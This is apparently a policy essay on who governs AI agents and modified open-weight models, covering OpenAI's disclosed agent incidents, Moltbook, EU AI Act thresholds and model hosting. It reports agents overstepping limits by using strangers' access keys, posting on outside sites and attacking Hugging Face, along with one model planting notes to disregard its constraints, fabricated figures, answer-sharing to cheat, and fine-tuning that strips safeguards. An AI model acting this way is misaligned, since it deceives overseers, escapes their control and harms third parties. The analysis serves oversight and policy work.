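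The six incidents show what the framework adds to the law. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), all of them involved unreleased research models or training runs. The AI Act's reporting duty does not cover this stage of development. One model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to disregard its constraints, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another used someone's exposed access key while looking for company earnings, then made up the figures when it couldn't find them. Agents also exchanged answers through an internal software repository and uploaded files to public hosting sites.

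OpenAI had known about some of this for some time. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI says it observed all six incidents in the previous six months, so it may have noticed the October case late.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, presented the framework as a voluntary step that could inform shared standards and regulation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had already told Nolan that a voluntary framework would not be enough. Johnston wants legislators to expand the existing transparency laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

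### What each party could see

The wiki's volunteer moderator saw a flood of unwanted pages and deleted them like spam. But the moderator had no way to know what task the agents were working on or to switch them off.

The researchers saw far more because they could reconstruct the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and compare them with its traffic. This let them recognize thousands of odd pages as the work of a single group of agents working together. They could not read the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI holds. They examined the wiki about two months after the activity had ended, and nobody had a duty to investigate.

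Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and the logs suggest that it did detect the problem, but only after they had been posting on a public website for four weeks. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days when they abruptly stopped, one day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. Outside researchers think the company probably intervened. The Next Web, however, writes that none of the monitoring in place caught the incident and that the researchers found it, not OpenAI. The public did not hear of it until September.

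The AI Office depended on OpenAI for its information. A company cannot report an incident it fails to notice, and it may decide not to report one it does not consider serious. The moderator and others affected had no evident reason to think of contacting an AI regulator about junk pages on a wiki.

### Traces on other websites

Other people began searching for more agent activity as soon as the researchers published their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, and found new sites within hours. A volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. The volunteers had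 not tied most of the sites to any company because they could read the agents' posts but could not see who was running the agents.

The evidence is better for some sites than for others. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several sites that researchers link to the agents from the wiki. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also used other people's access keys to get crime figures from an FBI website, although those figures were public. Some of the activity took place before or after the period the original report covered.

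This search method is likely to find more of the agents that researchers already know about. Agents that do not sign their posts, or that use different phrases, would be much harder to spot. The number of sites found so far is therefore weak evidence of how common such behavior is, or of whether other companies' agents do the same.

Even a perfect reporting law would achieve little for a site whose visitors nobody can identify, because it would be unclear who had to report. OpenAI and any other developer could check their own records for each of the 14 sites, but volunteers can only ask them to do so.

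### Cheating in groups

The wiki let agents learn from one another, so it matters whether seeing others cheat makes an agent more likely to cheat. If it does, an agent that passes a test alone could behave quite differently in a group. Cleaning up the wiki afterward might not be enough, because agents that had already seen a cheat could still cheat on the next task.

Outsiders cannot tell from the wiki's logs whether this happened on DseWiki. The jump in activity on 16 June looks like a habit spreading from agent to agent, but it would look much the same if OpenAI had started more agents that day. Telling the two apart would require comparing agents that read the wiki with similar agents that did not, and only OpenAI has the records for that. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of DeepMind agents that also started cheating, and counter-cheating, while working on mathematics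 problems.

### Whether harmless misbehavior needs a regulator

One could reasonably object that none of this is a regulator's business. Hardly anybody used the wiki, and the crime figures were public. Developers see strange behavior in training all the time, and if they had to report every instance, the few important reports might get lost among thousands of trivial ones. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented a lot of these incidents. On that view, OpenAI needed better engineering more than another reporting requirement.

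Von Arx, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. The timing makes this at least possible. A 15-day deadline counted from the first visits on 21 June would have ended on 6 July, and the 12 business days in OpenAI's later framework would have ended a day or two after that. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July.

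Even so, her claim is probably too strong. She and her co-authors believe that different agents carried out the attack, so shutting down the ones on the wiki would not have prevented it. OpenAI had also been receiving warnings from inside its own network since late May and had not stopped the evaluation, so it is not obvious that publishing one more warning would have made it stop.

The best argument for her side comes from 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to messages between agents and decided that the evaluation could continue. The day before, 33 addresses linked to the company had visited the wiki, where other agents on a harmless task had been organizing in much the same way. If the on-call staff had known this, they would have had good reason to treat the messages as part of a pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they knew. A duty to report the wiki incident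 would at least have made someone at the company write down what had happened and consider what it meant.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test with their safeguards off, so it was easy to blame the test for the breach. The agents on DseWiki were only looking up statistics. Olejnik concluded that such misbehavior may not be confined to security tests. Regulators could have judged the July breach better if they had already known that.

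So the objection holds against a duty to report every oddity, but it is much weaker where agents have acted on other people's systems without permission. Of the six incidents OpenAI published in September, three reached outside services and three stayed within its own training and tools. Requiring reports only for the first kind would have halved the number of reports and still covered the wiki incident.

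## Agents run by many different people

OpenAI ran all of its agents on the German wiki, so one company could have stopped them. Nobody could have stopped all the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) studied 90,704 agents active there between 28 January and 20 February. They ran on their users' own hardware and used models from several companies.

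### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger. A language model by itself only produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an agent also needs a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and a scaffold, which gives it access to tools. OpenClaw supplies both, and the user picks the model. Users can also install add-ons written by other people, such as one that lets the agent read email.

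Moltbook, created by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, worked much like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents were meant to post, comment and vote. Five groups of people had a part in what happened there, and each could see and stop different things.

| Who | What they could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's author and contributors | The code and any bugs that people reported | Future versions, but not copies already installed |
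| Model companies | Requests sent to their own models | A customer's access to those models |
| Users | Their own agent's activity and the public posts | Their own agent |
| Moltbook | Posts and accounts, but not the computers behind them | Posts and accounts, but not an agent's activity elsewhere |
| Makers of add-ons | Their own code, and usually little about how agents used it | New downloads of the add-on |

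Suppose an agent read a harmful instruction on Moltbook and passed it on. The agent's user could switch it off, but other agents might already have copied the post. Moltbook could delete every copy on its site, but some agents might have saved the instruction to their own files. A model company could block the requests it recognized, but it couldn't see agents that used a rival's model. The archive that Yee and Koh studied doesn't record which model each agent used, so outsiders could not have worked out whether one company's model was more likely to spread the instruction.

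### An exposed database

Moltbook had a near miss within days of its launch, when researchers at the security company Wiz found that it had left its database open to anyone who knew where to look. The database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let a stranger post as almost any agent on the site, and about 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Wiz told Moltbook, which secured the database within hours.

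Because agents read Moltbook's posts and could act on them, an intruder who used the poorly secured database to rewrite a popular post could have sent instructions to programs running on thousands of people's computers. Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was really an AI, so people may have written some of the posts that researchers later studied as the work of agents.

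This risk came close to having an owner. Moltbook could fix its own database, and data protection laws commonly require whoever holds email addresses to secure them. Moltbook only needed to know about the problem, and Wiz told it. It is much harder to name anyone who would have been responsible for dealing with a harmful instruction once it had spread from agent to agent.

Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. Meta bought Moltbook in March, so Moltbook now has a large, identifiable owner. But neither change gave anyone control over the copies of OpenClaw that people had already installed.

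### How much the agents did together

The evidence from Moltbook does not show agents acting as a powerful collective. Yee and Koh put 93.5% of the agents in a group that did almost nothing. They also found 10,323 "cascades", in which a phrase one agent had used appeared in other agents' posts. But they counted phrases as short as two words, so many of the cascades may be coincidences. They classified only six as involving behavior rather than text or skills.

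The sizes of the cascades are more worrying than their number. Most were small but a few were enormous, from which Yee and Koh infer that harmful content could occasionally spread very widely before anyone detected it. They also found that repetition had diminishing returns, so posting the same thing many times might not work well for an attacker.

The agents were not good at working together either. Among 60,045 technical threads, Yee and Koh identified 164 in which at least three agents collaborated on a problem for half an hour or more. Only 6.7% of these reached the paper's threshold for success, and on average they scored well below similar threads with a single agent. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the agents may have collaborated on harder problems. Working code and tests also raise the score, so a useful discussion that produced neither would score low.

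### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of agents fail into three types, based on whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. For example, two self-driving cars trying to let an ambulance through can block the road if one learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right.

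*Conflict* happens when agents pursue different goals in ways that leave people worse off. Suppose thousands of people tell their agents to get one of a clinic's last appointments. Each agent improves its chances by checking the booking page more often than the others, but all this checking crashes the page and nobody can book.

*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between agents. The standard example is price-setting. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German gas stations, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred from the pattern of price changes which stations used the software, so the finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

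Agents can collude in this sense without a secret deal or any exchange of messages. Suppose agents set the prices at two online shops that sell the same item, which costs each shop $10, to a total of 100 customers a day. Customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper and split evenly if the prices match. At $15, each shop makes $250 a day. If one cuts its price to $14, it wins every customer and makes $400. But if the other shop's agent matches the cut the next day, each shop makes $200. The first shop gained $150 on the day it cut its price, but it now makes $50 a day less than it did at $15, so three days of matched prices erase the gain. An agent built to maximize profit over a month will learn to leave the price at $15, and so will its rival. Customers then pay more than they would if the shops competed.

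### Why testing one model is not enough

Suppose a tester runs the first shop's agent against a simulated rival that always charges $15. The agent cuts its price to $14 and makes $400 every day. The tester sees an agent that competes hard on price and approves it. In the real market, the agent keeps its price up, even with the same instructions. The tester was right about how the agent behaved in the test, but the result depends on how the rival responds, and the test left that out.

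In the ambulance example, too, each car passes a test among cars that follow its own convention, and the failure appears only when cars following the two conventions share a road. A test of one booking agent would likewise show a well-behaved program that checks a page every few seconds.

Testing agents in groups would help. A developer can run many copies of its own agent together, or test it with rivals' publicly available agents. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The 90,704 agents on Moltbook could form about 4.1 billion pairs, before counting larger groups, and their users could change an agent's model, instructions or add-ons at any time. Developers also usually can't test with another company's private agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists evaluating groups of agents among the methods that researchers and standards bodies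 still have to develop.

### Tool makers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this structure suits agents poorly because the Act assumes that one can tell where an AI system begins and ends when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterward, and that responsibility divides cleanly among the people involved. These assumptions are less likely to hold for an agent that picks up new tools and interacts with other agents.

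Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. An agent that runs errands usually isn't high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk has further duties, but those apply to the model rather than to agents built on it.

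Gardhouse and colleagues call the result a problem of "many hands". Agents widen the knowledge gap that Reed and colleagues described between developers and users, and the company that builds an agent on someone else's model stands between the two. The Act relies heavily on providers to tell the next party what they know, but this doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone in the chain contributed to a failure.

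This scheme gives no separate role to someone who only makes a tool. Article 25(4) requires a supplier of tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and it exempts tools publicly available under a free and open-source license. A programmer could publish a free, open-source add-on that lets an agent spend money, and the article would not oblige the programmer to tell anyone how it might go wrong.

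There are decent reasons for the exemption. Many of these programmers are volunteers, and they cannot know every agent that will use their code. If publishing a small tool required legal paperwork, many would stop publishing. But on a network like Moltbook, there may be nobody in the Act's other roles either. The Act largely exempts open-source AI systems, probably including OpenClaw itself, and someone who runs an agent as a hobby is not a deployer. That leaves the model companies, and each sees only the traffic to its own models.

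Article 72 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to dealing with groups of agents. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI systems. However, each provider does this with its own data, and no one has to combine the results. If two providers each had half the evidence of a joint failure, both could meet their monitoring duties without either recognizing the failure.

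Regulators might recognize it, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that they have the means to do so. Agents make it harder to tell whether a national authority or the AI Office should act. Both also check AI systems only periodically, whereas agents act continuously.

### Three tiers of control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much control the parties share rather than by their legal roles.

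Under *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent. An insurer that uses several agents to process claims can inspect and stop all of them. Under *federated governance*, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules. None of them can act alone on the whole system, and their different interests cause new kinds of failure. In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority runs. A company can tightly limit what its agent may do there, but if it wants a general-purpose agent, it has to rely partly on controls that others provide.

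Good practice inside a company doesn't carry over to agents with different owners, because no single owner can change all of them. The insurer can fix a bad interaction by rewriting both agents, but the owner of one of two pricing agents can rewrite only its own and may lose money by doing so. Even in the first tier, a company may not use the control it has, as happened with the wiki.

Moltbook does not fit neatly into any tier. Its central operator could set rules for posts, as in a federated system, but those rules did not apply when agents acted on their users' computers or on the open internet. The framework also assumes that an organization governs at least one of the agents in an interaction, so it does not directly analyze interactions between two private individuals' agents, which probably made up much of Moltbook.

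### The case for existing law

UK regulators, by contrast, think most of this needs no new category of law. On 30 October 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, which sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The DRCF brings together the regulators for competition (the CMA), financial conduct (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom).

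On 8 October, the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November, the ICO said that any organization that develops or deploys AI agents is responsible for making sure its products comply with data protection law (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026).

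The argument for this position is strong. A company chooses to deploy an agent, profits from it, decides what it can access and can turn it off. If the agent's autonomy reduced the company's responsibility, companies would have a reason to hand their riskiest decisions to agents and supervise them less. Data protection and unfair trading laws also apply whether a person or a program caused the harm, so regulators can act now instead of waiting years for a statute on agents. American regulators seem to agree at least in part. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, companies are liable under US consumer protection law for what their agents do, although criminal hacking law may not reach as far.

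According to Neely's *AI agents* (2026), the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly got around protections. It has found nobody in breach, and the enquiries continue. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so within finance it reaches some companies that the AI Act's roles can miss. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on agents in online advertising, includes a chapter on assurance across the whole supply chain.

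The same forum had said in April that agentic AI was outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). That is compatible with the October statement, because a law can apply to a situation and still be hard to enforce there, for example when it is undecided who is responsible. The ICO also asked for evidence on six topics by 20 November, to inform a statutory code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one topic was who counts as the "controller", the party that data protection law holds responsible for how personal data is used.

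The four regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November to set out what they expect of companies that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He supports the regulators but points out that they are mainly concerned with consumers. To his knowledge, no senior figure in government had said how public services should deal with agents that act for citizens.

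### Two lawful agents and one high price

The two shops from earlier can test the regulators' position. Suppose each shop has done everything the law requires. It has tested its agent, made a manager responsible for it, and told the agent not to contact competitors. The agents still settle on $15, so customers overpay.

Existing law handles similar cases well. If the two agents had exchanged messages about future prices, the shops could hardly defend themselves by saying that no employee knew. UK competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, and a shop that lets its agent deal with competitors should answer for what the agent agrees. Two shops that knowingly share their pricing plans through a common supplier should also answer for doing so. In both cases a business has broken a rule, and under Nevinson's principle it cannot blame the software.

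The principle does not help when neither business has broken a rule. Each shop is fully responsible for its own agent, but that agent only watched a public price and responded to it, which the law allows. Competition law has long distinguished businesses that independently adapt to one another from businesses that coordinate. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else can plausibly explain them. Here, another plausible explanation is that each agent separately worked out that price cuts are unprofitable. Neither shop is therefore responsible for the harm the two agents cause together.

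High prices in markets with two sellers are not new, and the law tolerates them when people set the prices. It would be odd to punish a shop for using software to do what its manager could lawfully do by hand. But the law tolerates these prices partly because people find it hard to keep them high without talking to each other. Agents that check prices every minute and keep to the same strategy indefinitely could make such pricing common in markets where it used to be rare.

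The CMA can also investigate a whole market and, if some feature of that market harms competition, order changes even if nobody has broken the law. It can compel companies to hand over information, so it could compare both shops' records, which neither shop could lawfully do on its own. It has a general duty to promote competition, but it can choose which markets to examine and would first need some reason to suspect this one. So, strictly speaking, no institution owns the risk, though the CMA comes close.

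The CMA's tool works because high prices are a competition problem and the UK has a competition regulator with unusually broad powers. The clinic's crashed booking page is the same kind of harm, because thousands of people each sent a reasonable agent on a lawful errand. The clinic can limit how often any visitor loads the page, which may well be enough. If it isn't, there is no equivalent of a market investigation for websites. Many of the agents may also belong to private individuals, who aren't covered by the regulators' statements about "organizations".

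## Open-weight models changed after release

A model company could at least cut off a customer whose agent caused trouble on Moltbook. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter their own copy. The company cannot switch off or update those copies.

Suppose a start-up outside the European Union trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the weights away. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Someone else merges this version with another model and uploads the result under a new name. A small company then builds a chatbot on it. Under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, only the start-up clearly has duties, and they don't include testing whether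 the model is dangerous.

### How far a model can spread

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed how 1.86 million models on the site descend from one another. One fairly small family began with a single base model, IBM's Granite 3.1, and had 147 members across five generations by the time of the study. Eighteen of them derived directly from IBM's model. Five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

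*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7% were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes. This share is small, but it still amounts to many downloads because the total is very large.

 Deep lineages are therefore a small part of what people download, though a small share of a very large number.

Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that uploaders had declared. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but doing so is optional and nobody verifies the answer. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. Some of those were not derived from another model, so the number of derivatives is unknown.

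Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, which describes what the model does and how to use it, is on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that mention automatic generation. Licenses tend to become less restrictive too. The license for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When the license changes on a Gemma derivative, the new one most often has no such conditions. That may breach the original license, and people who download the derivative may never learn that the restrictions existed.

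### What the start-up has to do

When a developer uploads its own model to an online repository, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the developer, rather than the repository's host, as the model's provider. A provider normally has to write technical documentation for the AI Office and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

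The AI Act drops several of these duties for open-source models. If the start-up uses a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, it does not need either set of documentation or an EU representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

The exemption does not cover every model described as "open source." The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only license does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies above a certain number of users to ask for separate permission. The provider also cannot charge for the model or make people buy support to use it. The license may still include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

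The exemption also does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whatever the license. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The start-up's model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold, so the start-up can release it without testing for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

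There is a decent argument for the exemption, since public weights let outsiders examine a model directly. But a small company with no research staff can't easily do that, and it loses the documentation that the Act would otherwise guarantee it.

### One third of the original training

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) lists who bears provider duties among the questions that the Act's definitions leave open.

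Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave this threshold in April 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

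The threshold applies only to parties other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model. If the start-up fine-tunes its own model, its existing duties continue.

For many language models, a simple rule gives the approximate number of training operations, C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

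P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the start-up's model, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold | About 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
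| Hobbyist's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The hobbyist's fine-tuning amounts to 1/50,000 of the threshold. If forty people each did the same amount, one after another, their combined total would still be only about 1/1,250 of it.

The fallback threshold applies to modifiers who cannot be expected to know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the figure above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose. In this example the fallback threshold is about 63 times lower than the normal one, but the fine-tuning would still fall below it by a factor of about 800, so the hobbyist would gain nothing by claiming ignorance.

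The Commission intended the test to exclude most modifiers. It acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the test, and it expects the number to grow as people use more computing power to modify models. Modifiers who meet the test generally have to document only their own changes and new training data. However, a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk takes on the full safety duties and must notify the Commission.

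### Why computing is a poor measure of change

The number of operations measures the amount of training, not what the model learned. If one person fine-tunes the start-up's model on 100 million tokens of contract law and another on 100 million tokens of answers to dangerous requests, both use 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it does not intend that.

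Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in initial training would have. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach advanced capabilities while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which requires no extra training.

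The one-third threshold rises with the amount of data used in the original training, as well as with the model's size. The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models equally, because the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a larger model. But if the start-up had used 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the hobbyist could have used twice as much data before becoming a provider, although the model would be no larger and no harder to change.

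An alternative is to measure behavior directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest scoring both versions of a model on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

If a model's four scores change from 6, 5, 7 and 4 to 6, 5, 8 and 4, the distance between the two versions is 1. The study leaves policymakers to decide how large the distance must be before the changed version counts as a new model.

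This method might still miss the hobbyist's version, which is no more capable than the original and differs only in that it no longer refuses requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest that later work could measure tendencies too. They also know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The start-up therefore could not promise before release that its model would stay safe under small changes.

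One advantage of a computing threshold is that a hobbyist can calculate before starting whether a change will cross it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping such a threshold but adding a check on whether the change creates or increases a risk. They give the example of an organization that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If only original providers have duties, the organization has none, and the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning. The Act's rules for deployers of high-risk systems don't apply either, because a chatbot is not normally high-risk.

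Hacker and Holweg use this example to argue that the Act must treat some modifiers as providers. The Commission agrees in principle, but under its one-third threshold the same organization would not count as a provider if its fine-tuning used little compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change in risk was significant enough to make it one, but an organization reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect that.

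### From merging to use

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by taking a weighted average of fine-tunes that share a base, and needs almost no training. The guidelines count the computing that went into the models being combined toward the estimate of whether a merged model poses systemic risk, but they do not explain how to apply the one-third threshold to a merge. If the shared base counts only once, merging two small fine-tunes adds hardly anything to the total, so whoever merges them probably has no duties as a provider.

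Someone who re-uploads an unchanged copy of a model may have no obligations as a provider, since they have neither developed the model nor placed it on the market, where it was already available. Hacker and Holweg think that anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, as already happens with high-risk systems. They acknowledge that an uploader could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

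The small company is easier to classify because it sells a product. It is the provider of its chatbot but not of the underlying model. Its duties for an ordinary chatbot mainly concern transparency. If it adapted the system to screen job applicants, it would have the much heavier duties for high-risk systems once those take effect. A person who runs the model at home for private purposes is not even a deployer.

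The AI Act therefore puts safety duties on the company only if its use is high-risk, and the company may know very little about the model. The model may come with a short, automatically generated card that doesn't name the model it was derived from. The company would have no easy way to learn that a hobbyist had removed the safeguards two steps earlier.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that traces a model's parents by sampling its weights and comparing them with those of 37 well-known base models. It takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters and does not require downloading the whole file. In a test on 15 models, it named the correct parent for all 13 that had one to find, with no false matches. It can also estimate the proportions in a merge, because taking a weighted average of models averages their sampled weights in the same proportions.

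That is a small test, and people who want to hide a model's origin can disguise its weights. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an older one. The company could still use it to learn a good deal about where its model came from, though not whether the safeguards still work. Neither the company nor the hosting site has to run such a check.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

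In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. The Stanford study *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* had found hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset from which the model's developers had drawn their training images. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-protection nonprofit Thorn called the model a uniquely high risk. Besides the abuse material, its training data combined explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children, and offenders were using the model widely.

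IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before its removal. The article suggests that the removal was prompted by its writers' questions to the companies involved about why the model was still available. Runway instead called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

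It was hard to find anyone who accepted responsibility for the model. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred questions to Runway, which did not reply. Stability AI had paid for the computing but said it had neither released nor maintained that version. Civitai, another hosting site, continued to offer the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

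Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were still on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* labels one copy a mirror with no affiliation to Runway. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archival re-upload, and Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* offers a version converted from yet another copy. The removal may have reduced casual use, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

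Today's European rules might not cover Stable Diffusion. Its model card reports 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. In an example about a similar image generator, the Commission assumed that each chip could perform 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half capacity. On those assumptions, training Stable Diffusion took about 8.1 × 10²² operations, just below the usual threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. This estimate is rough, and the Commission can classify a model as general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold.

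A larger model would raise a different problem, because a recall order may not remove the copies already in circulation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to recall a general-purpose model from the market. But if the provider has already withdrawn the model, a recall order achieves nothing, and the people who host copies are probably not providers. If the provider has gone out of business, the Commission has no one to order, and people can keep copying the model. For an open-source model from outside the EU, there may never have been a European representative to contact.

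### What hosting sites can do

Hosting sites are probably the best remaining point of control, because many people get their models from a few of them and a site can delete a page without waiting for a regulator. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Payment processors had pressured Civitai to act. They had no duty to govern AI, but they could stop processing its payments. Researchers found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

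404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users quickly re-uploaded more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people find a banned model by its old name or by its hash, a code computed from the file's contents. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people.

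This case supports hosting controls, because the copies that 404 Media found amount to only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. More may exist elsewhere, but users had to organize a large effort to save even these. Someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. Hugging Face could also have used the same hashes to block exact copies. A small change to a file produces a different hash, so catching altered versions would require comparing the weights themselves.

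Hosts therefore have real power and could get much of the information they need, but they mostly have no duty to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to deal with notices about illegal content, but not to monitor everything users upload. It is also unclear when a model counts as illegal content rather than a tool for making it. Hosts cannot reach copies already on people's own computers.

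### Criminal law and the case for openness

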